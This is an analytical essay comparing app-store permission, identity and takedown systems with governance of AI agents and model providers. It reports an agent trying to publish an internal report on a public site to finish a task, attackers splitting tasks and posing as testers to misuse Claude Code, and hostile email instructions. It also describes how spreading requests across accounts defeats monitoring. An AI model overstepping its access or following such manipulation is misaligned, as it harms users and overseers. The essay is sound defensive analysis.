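iPhones already asked for sensitive access when an app first tried to use it, and Android adopted the same approach in 2015 with version 6. The receipt app now asks for the camera when someone is about to photograph a receipt, so the reason is obvious. The person can also refuse and keep the app. Android developers had three years to make the change. Mayya and Viswanathan (2019), in *Delaying Informed Consent*, describe the choice this gave them: upgrade and get the latest features, or wait and keep better access to users' data.

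Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, followed 1,719 people in ten countries for 30 days on their own phones. Participants made about 36,000 decisions on apps' permission requests and refused 16.7% of the time. They refused 26.9% of the requests they hadn't expected and 12.2% of those they had.

Users refused 7.1% of permission requests that came with an explanation and 15.4% of those that did not. The lower refusal rate is good news only if the explanations are reliable, and Cao and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which a significant proportion of the stated purposes were wrong. Dishonest developers can presumably write reassuring explanations too.

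The bigger weakness is that the phone prompts the user once, and the app may then use the permission thousands of times. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) gave 36 people modified phones that logged every use of a permission for a week. The phones recorded 27 million uses, 75% of them when the person had no sign that the app was running. Apps obtained sensitive data, mostly locations and text messages, about 5,100 times per person per day, or once every 17 seconds, which is too often for a phone to prompt the user each time.

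Afterwards, the researchers showed participants screenshots from moments when an app had used a sensitive permission. Participants would have blocked 35% of 423 such requests, usually because the app didn't seem to need the data or because they considered it private.

*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) compared different times to ask for permission in a larger experiment, which followed 131 people for an average of 32 days. About once a day, participants answered a prompt on their phone about whether they would have allowed something an app had just done. Asking at first use would have matched these answers 84% of the time, and asking at installation only 25%. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, matched 96.8% of the answers by learning from each person's earlier ones and prompting only when its confidence was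 low.

Participants in this experiment wanted to block 60% of requests, compared with the 16.7% that people refused in the study by Cao and colleagues. One reason is that refusing had no effect on the phone, so participants could object without losing a feature. The experiment also asked about background use, which ordinary prompts rarely reveal. The low refusal rate for prompts therefore doesn't mean people are happy with everything an app does after they agree.

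### Smaller grants and automatic expiry

Later versions of Android and iOS let people give apps more limited access. Android 10 added an option to share location only while using an app, and people in the study by Cao and colleagues chose it for two-thirds of the location grants they made on that version. For 24% of the grants that the researchers asked about, people would have preferred a temporary grant. Android 11 added one-time access to location, the camera and the microphone. Both systems also let people share an approximate location, which is enough for a weather forecast.

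People seldom take permissions back. In *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), 57.9% of the users studied had never revoked a permission, because they saw no reason to, didn't know how or hadn't thought of it. Android now automatically removes permissions from apps that nobody has opened for months, but an app that someone opens every day keeps its permissions.

A picker lets an app avoid requesting broad access. If someone wants to add one photo to the receipt app, iOS can show the photo library outside the app and give the app only the chosen picture. The user is choosing a photo anyway, so no separate permission prompt is needed. Apple tells developers to use a picker where possible instead of requesting access to all of someone's photos or contacts.

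### The tracking prompt and privacy labels

Since 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, iOS withholds the advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognize the same phone in different apps. Apple also forbids developers from making features depend on consent or paying people for it.

When a user refuses tracking, an app loses access to the phone's advertising identifier, but it may still have an email address or enough details about the phone to recognize the user. Apple's rules prohibit using those to get around a refusal, but iOS can't detect how a company combines data on its own servers. The number of people who refuse therefore measures how often apps lose the identifier, and could overstate how much tracking stops.

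Privacy labels are summaries in the App Store of the data an app collects. Developers fill them in themselves, and the labels don't restrict access. Apple's *App privacy details on the App Store* requires developers to include data collected by their partners, such as advertising companies. An honest developer can easily get this wrong. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019) notes that developers mostly use advertising libraries with their default settings and may not understand the privacy consequences.

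Similar disclosures have a poor record. Some Android apps gave wrong explanations, and few of the custom GPT actions described earlier clearly disclosed what they collected. Apple's labels may be more accurate because they use fixed categories, but a shopper can't tell an accurate label from a false one.

### Permissions the platform has to approve

For some capabilities, the platform decides whether an app may ask the user for access at all. In 2018, Google restricted which apps could read text messages and call records, and it later reported that the number of apps with access to this data fell by 98% (Google, 2020). Some useful apps probably lost features, but changing the wording or timing of a prompt has no comparable effect. Apple similarly requires companies to request its permission before offering an app that manages other people's devices, and it accepts VPN apps only from organizations.

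Google has also reduced permission requests by warning developers. In 2017 it began comparing each app submitted for testing with 150 to 200 similar apps. If almost none of them used a permission that the app requested, Google warned the developer, who could ignore the warning. Peddinti and colleagues, who worked at Google, found that 59% of the apps that received a warning later dropped permissions, a change that affected over 55 billion installs. Some developers would have dropped them anyway, but removals increased significantly after the warnings began.

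Google says it prevented more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data in 2025. This figure is weaker evidence than the 98% fall because Google doesn't define "excessive" in its announcement or report how many apps still had such access. It also has the same weakness as Google's count of blocked apps.

To separate the changes that reduced access from those that mainly gave users more responsibility, consider someone who taps "Allow" every time:

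| Design | What the app can access |
| --- | --- |
| List at installation | Everything on the list, indefinitely |
| Request at first use | Everything it asks for, from then on |
| One-time or approximate option | The same, unless the person picks the smaller grant |
| Automatic expiry | The same, until the app has gone unused for months |
| Picker | Only the items the person selects |
| Tracking prompt | The advertising identifier |
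| Privacy label | Whatever it could access without the label |
| Platform approval | Nothing that Apple or Google has refused |

Pickers, permission expiry and platform approval protect people who don't pay attention to permission requests. First-use prompts help them a little, because an app may never request data for a feature they don't open. The other designs help only people who pay attention, and Felt and colleagues found that such people were a minority.

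### Consent before data goes to an AI company

In November 2025, Apple applied the consent-prompt approach to AI by revising Guideline 5.1.2(i), which now requires an app to disclose when it will share personal data with third-party AI and to get explicit permission first. *Apple tightens App review rules on AI data sharing* (Storyboard18, 2025) describes this as the first time Apple had named AI companies in its privacy rules, although the guideline already required consent for sharing personal data. Apple can remove apps that break the rule (Sifaoui, 2025, *Apple updates App Store rules on data use*).

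If the receipt app sends photographs to a model provider to read the totals, its developer has to add a consent screen. A developer's post on Apple's forum, *iOS App Review*, quotes a rejection notice that lists Apple's requirements. The app must state what data it will send, name the recipient and ask before sending anything. Its privacy policy must confirm that the recipient protects the data equally well. This developer, whose app used Google's Gemini, had added separate consent for each feature and sent Apple a video of it, but Apple was still rejecting the app and the developer couldn't find out why.

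The rule gives people a real choice if the app still works after they refuse. But it is hard to enforce, because an app can send data to its developer's server, which can then forward it to an AI company without the phone detecting it. The rule also suits agents poorly, because a person who agrees once to share their email with a model provider is also agreeing to share messages they haven't yet received, from people who never consented.

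### How often people approve an agent's actions

Agent products combine broad permissions with frequent prompts. A user typically connects an account or folder once, as in Claude Cowork, and the agent may then use it for any task. Coding agents also ask the user to approve individual actions. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file, and the user can approve the action once or save a rule that approves similar actions in future.

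Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic article. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone can't show this, because most commands are harmless. If one prompt in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%.

By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered tools like Python, which can run almost any program, so they were nearly as broad as approving everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

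Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command that did nothing if approved. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a professional protecting a company's database might do better. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, and it matches what Android users told Felt and colleagues about getting used to warnings.

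### Automatic approval and its errors

Anthropic's response was auto mode, in which software makes most of these decisions. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans in August 2026, and OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it handles an action:

1. Claude Code allows actions that only read or search, and edits to files inside the project, without further checks.
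2. For anything else, a classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving.
3. A fast first check flags anything that might be dangerous. A slower second check then reasons about the flagged actions.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

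The classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. People had approved 800 of the commands it blocked, and they caught only six that it missed. Requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%, and it would have meant asking people about every command.

Anthropic's earlier tests give a less flattering picture:

| Test | Error | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
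| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | Allowed the action | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Allowed the leak | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate matters most because it comes from real mistakes by agents that were trying to help. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The first check alone missed fewer of these actions (6.6%), but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones, about 20 times as many as the full system.

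Anthropic has since improved the classifier, reducing the share of Apollo Research's synthetic attacks that it missed from 12% to 7%. Apollo Research is an AI safety company. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is suggestive at best, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

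Automatic approval is probably safer than a tired person clicking "yes", but not safer than a careful reviewer. Anthropic concedes this and recommends human review for high-stakes changes. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* also advises people to run auto mode in an isolated environment.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. People also have trouble judging what they have agreed to when they grant an agent access to a mailbox.

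### One email task with three different grants

"Read and send email" is a reasonable permission for a phone's mail app, because the developer largely decided in advance what the app does with messages. An AI agent may do something different with them every day, and whether an action is harmful depends on details the permission doesn't specify.

Whether an agent should be allowed to take an action depends partly on its purpose. An agent may need to open a salary letter to answer a question about payroll, but not to reply to a supplier. The order of actions matters as well. Reading a contract and writing to a stranger may each be fine, but an agent that writes to the stranger after reading the contract may leak it. The recipient also matters, because sending an attachment to the company's lawyer can be routine while sending the same attachment to a competitor can be disastrous.

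Anthropic describes a case of this kind from its own offices. When Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to complete the task by publishing the same report on a public code-sharing site, where outsiders could read it. Auto mode blocked the attempt, and Anthropic has since made the classifier check whether the destination for code is public or private.

Suppose that a supplier emails the finance team to ask whether an invoice has been paid. The bank's confirmation is in a separate message. The team could give its agent any of three grants (the size of the mailbox is invented):

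| Grant | Messages the agent can read | Who can receive its email | Worst likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full mailbox | 40,000 | Anyone | It sends confidential documents to a stranger |
| One thread | 6 | People already in the thread | It gives the supplier a wrong answer |
| Draft without sending | 40,000 | Nobody, until a person sends the draft | A person sends a bad draft without checking it |

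With access to the full mailbox, the agent finds the bank's message and replies within a minute. It could also follow a hostile instruction in any other message and send what it finds to anyone.

An agent with access to one thread can't find the bank's confirmation, so someone has to select that message too. This takes a few seconds and gives the agent seven messages instead of 40,000. A hostile instruction in the thread could do little damage, because the agent can write only to people who already have most of what it can read. But the agent could quote more of the bank's message than the supplier should see.

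The third grant keeps the convenience of searching the whole mailbox but depends on someone checking the draft. A person answering one supplier will probably notice an unexpected attachment. Someone approving 60 drafts a day may not, if they behave like Anthropic's testers. There is some reason for optimism, because Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them and only 3% of individual requests. A draft is closer to a plan, since the user can judge it without technical knowledge. (People may also reject plans more often because they want something different, and not because they are reading more carefully.)

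A combination would work better than any of the three. The agent could reply to existing threads by itself and ask only before writing to a new recipient or attaching a file. If three of the day's 60 emails needed approval, the person would have three decisions and more reason to take each one seriously. Apple's rule for apps that contact people from a user's address book would suit the prompt. The app must first show the user what the message will say and who will appear to have sent it.

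### Which permission designs suit agents

Of the mobile permission designs, pickers, which let users choose the specific items an app can access, carry over best to AI agents. People already know which folder or email thread a task concerns, and selecting it limits the agent's access without a separate warning. Pickers don't work for open-ended tasks, such as finding every unpaid invoice, where the agent has to search before anyone knows what it needs.

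Expiring permissions could work better for agents than they do on phones. Android infers from months of disuse that someone no longer needs an app, whereas many agent tasks have a clear end. When an agent is replying to a supplier, for example, the platform could withdraw access to the thread as soon as the reply is sent. A recurring task would need longer access, but the platform could still limit that access to the task.

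A list of permissions shown at installation is the design most worth avoiding. Agent platforms risk repeating it when they treat installing a skill as approval for everything the agent might do with it. Prompts at first use are better and make sense for connecting a new account, but they provide little protection once the agent moves on to a different task.

Platforms could also approve the most dangerous powers themselves, as Google does for text messages. An add-on might need a special review before it could make payments or set up automatic email forwarding. For less dangerous powers, a marketplace could warn a developer, as Google does, that almost no similar add-on needs to send email, for example. The marketplace could make this comparison only if add-ons declared the access they need.

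## Developer accounts: identity checks, monitoring and bans

Apple can reject a fraudulent app, but its developer can submit another the next day. App stores therefore try to control who submits software as well as what they submit. They tie every app to an account, charge for the account, and close it if its owner seriously breaks the rules. Model providers can also close accounts, and they have an advantage over app stores because they can watch what a developer does with the model every day.

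### What makes a developer answerable

The developer of the receipt app pays Apple $99 a year to publish it, according to Apple's *Payment*. Under Apple's *Identity verification*, the developer must also give a legal name, phone number and address. Apple refuses aliases and P.O. boxes, and it sometimes asks for a photo of an identity document. According to *How we fought bad apps and bad actors in 2023* (2024), Google asks companies for a D-U-N-S number, which identifies a business in a commercial register, and requires developers with new personal accounts to test an app before publishing it.

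The signing key then connects the account to the software. If the receipt app turns out to steal photographs, Apple can trace it to the account, find everything else the account published, and look for other accounts with the same payment card. A real name also makes legal action easier. Google has sued two people it accused of uploading fake investment and cryptocurrency apps.

A ban removes all of a developer's listings at once. A company with a popular app would lose its income from the store and its means of sending users updates, so it has strong reasons to obey the rules. Someone who opened an account last week to publish one scam app would lose almost nothing except the cost of opening another account.

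That cost determines how much a ban is worth. If an account costs *c* dollars and a fraud earns *g* dollars a day, the fraud pays whenever the account survives longer than *c*/*g* days. Suppose that a fake app earns $20 a day (all the amounts here except Apple's fee are invented):

| Cost of a new account | The fraud loses money if the ban comes within |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | No ban is fast enough |
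| $99, Apple's fee | 5 days |
| $400, the fee plus a borrowed identity | 20 days |

A store can make fraud unprofitable by finding it sooner or by making accounts more expensive. If accounts are free, the store can only try to find fraud sooner, and that never fully works. An attacker's costs depend on the cheapest account available. If criminals can buy a stolen account for $50, a stricter identity check for new developers won't raise their costs above $50 until the store gets better at spotting stolen accounts.

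### Apple's bans rose while Google's fell

Apple closed 193,035 developer accounts in 2025, 192,702 of them for fraud and 333 under export-control rules. The total was about a third higher than in 2024, when it closed more than 146,000 over fraud concerns, according to Apple (2025). Apple (2026) reports that it also turned away more than 138,000 people who tried to enrol in 2025, about the same number as a year earlier.

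Many of the closed accounts probably never had an app in the store. Apple removed 90,608 apps for fraud in 2025. Even if each came from a different account, at least 102,000 (53%) of the accounts Apple closed for fraud had no app removed for fraud that year. Apple may have linked some of these accounts to people it had already banned. Closing an account before it has an app in the store does more good than closing it later, because nobody has installed anything yet.

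Google's figures went the other way. The first row of the table comes from Google's *How we fought bad apps and bad actors* (2023) and the others from its later annual accounts:

| Year | Accounts banned | Apps blocked | Bans per 1,000 blocked apps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 173,000 | 1.43 million | 121 |
| 2023 | 333,000 | 2.28 million | 146 |
| 2024 | 158,000 | 2.36 million | 67 |
| 2025 | 80,000 | 1.75 million | 46 |

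Google tightened its identity and testing requirements in 2023, and developer bans fell by half in each of the next two years. Google attributes the fall to deterrence. The timing fits, but the number of blocked apps rose slightly in 2024. If deterrence alone explains that year's fall in bans, the remaining bad developers must each have submitted about twice as many bad apps. Google might instead have become slower to ban developers whose apps it blocked.

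Part of the fall also comes from starting in 2023, when bans peaked. Measured from 2022, bans fell by 54% rather than 76%. Google may have changed what it counted, too. It said it banned accounts in 2023 for violations such as confirmed malware and repeated severe policy breaches, and in 2024 for trying to publish harmful apps.

Android Authority (2025) reported that Google Play also shrank from about 3.4 million apps at the start of 2024 to 1.8 million in April 2025, after Google adopted stricter quality rules. People who make money from large numbers of worthless apps may have given up on the store. That would be a success for Google, though identity checks might have had little to do with it.

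Or the attackers may have gone elsewhere. As bans fell, the number of new malicious apps that Google found outside its store grew from 5 million in 2023 to 13 million in 2024 and 27 million in 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*. The growth overstates any migration, because the first figure came from a scanning method that Google had only just introduced. But if some attackers did move, Google Play's users became safer while people who install apps from other places faced more risk.

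Apple also checks identities, yet its numbers rose, which makes it harder to generalize that these checks deter fraudsters. The surge in new apps may have brought more fraudsters to Apple's store, or Apple may have become better at finding them. I think Google's numbers reflect some deterrence, some migration and some change in counting, in unknown proportions. It would be much more informative to know how long a bad account survives and how many banned developers come back.

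### Identity checks for apps outside Google's store

In August 2025, Google decided to extend identity checks to apps distributed outside its store, where attackers had moved. Under Android developer verification, developers prove their identity to Google and register each app's identifier and signing key, even if they never use Google Play. When someone installs an app, a service on the phone checks whether its developer has registered it. Google doesn't review the app's code as part of this process, so registration shows only who the developer is.

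The first phase of Google's developer verification began on September 30 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand and covered seven stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store (Google, *Android developer verification*, 2026). The worldwide rollout starts in January 2027 with the same seven stores, and Google will extend it to every source of apps over the following months (Pogorelec, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, 2026). Registered apps already account for more than 99% of Android installs.

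Developers and users who don't want to take part have a few options:

- Students and hobbyists can open a limited account without paying a fee or showing government ID, and share their apps with up to 50 devices.
- People with some technical skill can install an unregistered app from a computer.
- Anyone else can use what Google calls the advanced flow, which includes a 24-hour wait, as Simons (2026), in *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, reports.

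The one-day wait gives victims of a common phone scam time to hang up and ask somebody. In this scam, the caller pretends to be from a bank and talks the victim through installing a malicious app. The 50-device limit makes it harder to distribute apps anonymously at scale. An attacker would need 2,000 limited accounts to reach 100,000 phones.

*Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) justifies the scheme with a Google analysis that found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. Kotzias and colleagues measured a far smaller gap in 2019, when an install from an alternative market was 2.4 to 3.6 times as likely to be unwanted. Both figures can be right, because Google's covers files from web browsers and messaging apps as well as organized stores, and it counts malware, a narrower category than unwanted software. But Google's figure is a poor argument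 for applying the same rule to a carefully run alternative store as to an app downloaded from a link in a text message.

F-Droid has the best claim to be such a store. It offers about 3,800 free, open-source apps. According to Heise's *F-Droid*, its team checks that an app's source code is public and contains no trackers, then builds the app from that code and usually signs it with F-Droid's own key. Whoever wrote the app, users can therefore be confident that it matches code anyone can inspect. F-Droid says the new rule would end the project as it now exists, because it can't force volunteers to register with Google and can't claim their apps' identifiers on their behalf.

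Google has since published a guide for open-source registries and let other stores register apps for developers who authorize it. This reduces the paperwork but doesn't help when an app's author has disappeared or refuses to give Google a name. F-Droid's check of the code is also arguably better evidence of safety than an identity document.

The campaign Keep Android Open objects more broadly that malware authors can register while dissidents often can't, and that Google has a record of removing apps when authoritarian governments demand it. It also objects that the advanced flow takes nine steps and depends on Google Play Services, which Google can change without updating Android. Malware authors can indeed register, but that doesn't defeat the scheme, which is meant to make it harder for them to try again after a ban. The point about dissidents is stronger. Someone who writes a tool for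 evading censorship needs to reach many users without giving their name, and Google now makes them choose between reach and anonymity unless their users will put up with the nine steps.

### Accounts one week old

In early 2026, ClawHub had almost none of these obstacles. Publishing a skill there required an instruction file and an account more than a week old. Li and colleagues report that by February 5, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677 of them.

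Banning 12 accounts would have dealt with all 1,184 skills, but nothing distinguished those accounts in advance from other new publishers, and their owners could have returned a week later under 12 new names. The one-week wait delays only the first attack, because someone who registers 100 accounts today can use them one after another from next week on.

Li and colleagues found that no skill marketplace ties publication to a verified identity, so users have to judge skills by their popularity, which fake accounts can inflate. In the ClawHub attacks, easily created accounts helped the attackers both publish malicious skills and recommend them. One of these skills reached the top of its category before anyone discovered it was malicious.

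Li and colleagues propose that verified publishers sign their skills and that marketplaces reserve names for their verified owners. Both measures would make it harder to impersonate a well-known brand, and neither would require changing the skill format. The open MCP Registry takes a weaker approach, checking that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain on which a tool server's name is based. However, a GitHub account is free and a domain costs only a few dollars.

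Verification would not stop every attack. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security submitted a malicious skill to an open-source community repository, and the maintainers reviewed and accepted it. The researchers eventually gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Checking the identities of the repository's owners would not have prevented this, because the owners were honest. Checking contributors as well would put off many volunteers, and these researchers would presumably have passed.

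AI marketplaces could adopt a compromise like Google's limited accounts. They could let anonymous newcomers publish but limit how many skills each can list and how many people can install them, then raise the limits once the newcomers verify their identity or build a record. With a limit of five skills per new account, the 12 ClawHub accounts could have published only 60. The attackers would have needed 237 accounts to publish all 1,184. That would still cost little if accounts are free, but so many registrations would be easier to notice.

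### What a model provider can see

Apple sees an app when its developer submits it but learns little about how people use it afterwards. A provider that runs its AI model on its own servers handles every request to the model but may never see the finished product.

| | What the provider normally has | What it normally lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | The developer's instructions, the user's request and the model's reply | What anyone did with the reply |
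| People | The account holder's contact and payment details | The identity of the person using the product |
| Workflow | The order and timing of requests, and whatever data the product sends back to the model | Steps carried out by other software or other companies' models |

Suppose a product uses a model to write a text message telling a customer that a parcel is waiting and that they owe a $2 delivery fee. A courier company might send that message, and so might a fraudster. The provider can't tell which from the request alone, but it may learn more from the account as a whole. A courier will use one company name in all its messages, while a fraudster may ask for versions in the names of six couriers and two tax offices.

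No company could have people read all this traffic, so monitoring generally works in stages:

1. A classifier examines the request, the reply or both for signs of forbidden use, such as malware or fraud. It can block the reply immediately.
2. The provider adds up the flags on each account.
3. A reviewer reads some of the flagged exchanges and compares them with what the developer claims to be doing.
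4. The provider warns the developer, restricts the account or closes it, and then looks for related accounts.

Warnings matter more here than in an app store, because the developer may be honest and the misuse may come from a user. If one pupil uses a tutoring site to write threats, the flags appear on the site's account, and a ban would cut off every other pupil. OpenAI lets developers attach a coded identifier for each end user to their requests, which makes it possible to block one person instead of the whole product. But the developer has to supply the identifiers, and a dishonest developer could invent them.

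### Why monitoring also depends on the cost of accounts

Adding up an account's flags works well only if an attacker sticks to one account. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of harmless requests and 30% of requests from a fraud operation. If the operation sends 1,000 requests from one account, that account will get about 300 flags, while an honest account with as many requests would get about 10, so a reviewer would almost certainly notice the difference.

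Now suppose that the operation spreads its requests over 500 accounts, two to each. About 255 of them get at least one flag. So do 2% of honest accounts that make two requests, and if there are a million of those, the provider has 19,900 more flagged accounts to check. Only one in 79 would belong to the fraudsters. The classifier is exactly as accurate as before. The attacker has defeated it by opening accounts. (The numbers are again invented.)

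Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on its answers. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a business customer. Much of the access came through resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the requests made to collect training data with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

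Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its model, so this case doesn't show how hard it works to catch misuse that harms only other people. The figures also cover only what it found, so, like counts of blocked apps, they can't show what share of misuse a provider catches.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations. The attackers divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless separately and told Claude that it was helping a security company test its defences. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, then spent ten days working out its extent and banning accounts as it found them. Monitoring stopped the campaign, but only after the attackers had broken into a small number of the organizations. An app store's review of Claude Code would have found nothing wrong,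 because the problem was how the attackers used it.

### Where the provider's view ends

Privacy commitments limit monitoring even on the provider's own servers. Businesses send contracts, medical notes and unreleased code to models, and many will buy access only if the provider promises to delete the text quickly or never store it. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but a reviewer can't read the request once the text is gone. The provider could keep the classifier's scores without the text. It would then know how many times each account was flagged, but wouldn't have the evidence needed to tell a fraudster from a courier.

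Resellers sit between the model provider and the app developer. Some are legitimate, such as the large cloud companies, which often run a model on their own machines under their own privacy terms. The provider may then see none of the requests and have to rely on the cloud company to watch for misuse. Other resellers buy ordinary accounts and sell access to anyone who pays. A reseller's thousands of customers look like one busy developer to the provider, which may have to either tolerate a few criminals or cut off everyone.

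A developer can also split a scam among several providers. One model finds the names of a company's accountants, a second writes a polite email about an overdue invoice, and a third produces a web page with a payment form. Each request is ordinary office work, and no provider sees enough of the plan to recognize the scam. Providers could share details of suspicious accounts, but some of those customers may have done nothing wrong.

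People can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, so the developer receives no requests to monitor and has no account to close. These models also make bans by other providers less effective, because a ban hinders someone only to the extent that they need something the free models can't do. A fraudster who loses access to a leading model can write scam emails with a free one, and the victims may not notice the difference.

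### Showing identification to use a model

This is a good reason for providers to concentrate identity checks on their strongest models, where a banned user has the fewest substitutes. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organizations to verify themselves with a government identity document before using some of its advanced models through its API. Each document could verify only one organization every 90 days, or about four a year. If every fraudulent account needed a separate organization, a network of 24,000 accounts would need about 6,000 documents over a year, whereas previously it might have needed only email addresses and payment cards.

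In February 2026 OpenAI introduced a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified security professionals fuller use of its models' hacking abilities. A request to find a weakness in a bank's website reads the same whether it comes from the bank's security team or from a thief, so a classifier can't tell the two apart. The provider can answer more freely if it knows who is asking and can find them again.

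Like Android's checks, these shut out some legitimate users, including researchers from countries whose documents the provider doesn't accept and people with a good reason to stay anonymous. Providers can limit the harm by leaving their weaker models open to unverified users, much as Google lets hobbyists share an app with a few dozen devices. Verified accounts also become worth stealing, so they need at least as much monitoring as anonymous ones. If a hospital's security team suddenly starts testing the defences of a bank in another country, the provider should ask what has changed, even though the hospital passed its identity check.

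## Takedown and remote disabling

Dealing with a harmful app takes four steps: detecting the harm, removing the listing, stopping the installed copies and telling the people affected. A store can remove the listing without trying to stop the installed copies, so an app may stay on people's phones after Google or Apple bans its developer.

| Step | Android phone | iPhone | Skill from ClawHub |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
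| Detect the harm | Google, antivirus apps, researchers | Apple, researchers | ClawHub's scanners, researchers |
| Remove the listing | Whichever store lists the app | Apple, or another marketplace where the law allows one | ClawHub |
| Stop installed copies | Google | Apple | Whoever installed the skill |
| Tell affected users | Google, antivirus apps | Apple | Nobody in particular |

Phone users can also delete an app themselves, but they first have to learn that something is wrong with it.

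### Remote removal on phones

In June 2010, Google remotely removed two apps that did almost no harm. A security researcher had published them with misleading descriptions to see whether people would download them. *Exercising Our Remote Application Removal Feature* (Cannings, 2010) explains that the apps had no access to private data and that most people soon uninstalled them. After the researcher withdrew the listings, Google deleted the remaining copies from people's phones.

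The first use against real malware came in March 2011, according to Dark Reading's *Google Targets Android Malware Using Kill Switch*. Google learned on a Tuesday evening that its store contained malicious apps. Cannings (2011), in *An Update on Android Market Security*, describes what it did next:

1. Google removed the apps from the store within minutes and suspended the developers' accounts.
2. It began deleting the apps remotely from affected phones.
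3. It sent those phones a security tool to undo the changes the apps had made. The apps had exploited flaws in Android, so deleting them might not have shut the attackers out.
4. It emailed the phones' owners, with a second email to follow once the tool had worked.

Google was still cleaning phones on Saturday, four days after removing the listings. A newer version of Android had already fixed the flaws, but many phones didn't have it.

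Google now removes and disables apps on users' phones through Play Protect, which checks apps when people install them and scans phones periodically, wherever the apps came from. According to Google's *On-device protections*, Play Protect removes the most harmful apps automatically and disables less harmful ones. A disabled app can't run, but it stays on the phone with its data, and the user can turn it back on. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain cases, because the user can undo a mistake in a few taps without losing data.

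Play Protect warns Android users about serious threats but doesn't notify them when a developer withdraws an app, according to PhoneArena's *Google might let you know what apps on your phone are unsafe*. Google is reportedly working on a message to tell users that an app has left the store and will receive no more updates.

Apple can also disable apps that people have already installed, as Steve Jobs confirmed in 2008. In 2019 it revoked a certificate that Facebook used to distribute apps to its staff, and those apps stopped working on employees' iPhones. But Apple's annual transparency report has no count of apps disabled on phones, so outsiders can't tell how often Apple uses this power.

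### What Apple removes from its store

Of the 166,899 apps that Apple removed from the App Store in 2025, 90,608 (54%) were fraudulent. Apple removed another 72,271 (43%) under its Design guideline, as part of what a footnote describes as a continuing cleanup of outdated apps. The remaining 4,000 or so include 1,177 removed for infringing intellectual property and 360 for sexual content. The cleanup is useful, but those removals are a poor measure of how much harmful software Apple found.

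Apple doesn't report how long the fraudulent apps had been available. An outside study, *Demystifying Removed Apps in iOS App Store* (Lin, 2021), compared daily snapshots of the store from January 2019 to April 2020 and found that 1,033,488 apps disappeared at least once. Half of them had been listed for more than 1,000 days, and only 10% for fewer than 100.

Most of these apps were probably just old, so this doesn't show that Apple took years to notice bad ones. About 67% had gone at least a year without an update, and 85% had no user ratings. Lin also couldn't tell whether Apple or the developer had removed an app, and over a third of the apps later came back. Lin measured each app's lifetime from its release, so an app that became fraudulent on its 990th day and disappeared ten days later would count as having lasted 1,000 days.

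Lin's smaller sample of popular apps is more informative. It contained 854 removed apps that had last ranked in the top ten of their categories. Lin inferred likely reasons for removal in 722 cases, often more than one per app, from reviews, descriptions and search keywords. Apple's own reasons may differ. Of the 722 apps, 488 had manipulated their rankings, 405 had false descriptions and 400 contained illegal content. Many were gambling apps in disguise. One posed as a weather forecast and had nearly 120,000 user ratings when it disappeared, though some of those may have been fake.

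### How long harmful apps stay on Android

The best measurements of persistence, meaning how long a harmful item stays available or installed, come from Android. Shen, Vervier and Stringhini (2021), in *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps*, used records from 11.7 million devices that ran Norton's mobile security app between January 2019 and February 2020. They used the same test for harmful apps as Kotzias and colleagues, so the category includes apps with aggressive advertising as well as malware.

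The researchers had no access to the stores' records, so they relied on data from the phones. They defined a file's persistence in a market as the time between the first and last installs they observed from that market, and its persistence on a device as the time between its first and last detections on that device.

| Where the harmful app was | Average persistence |
| --- | --- |
| Google Play | 77 days |
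| Bazaar | 66 days |
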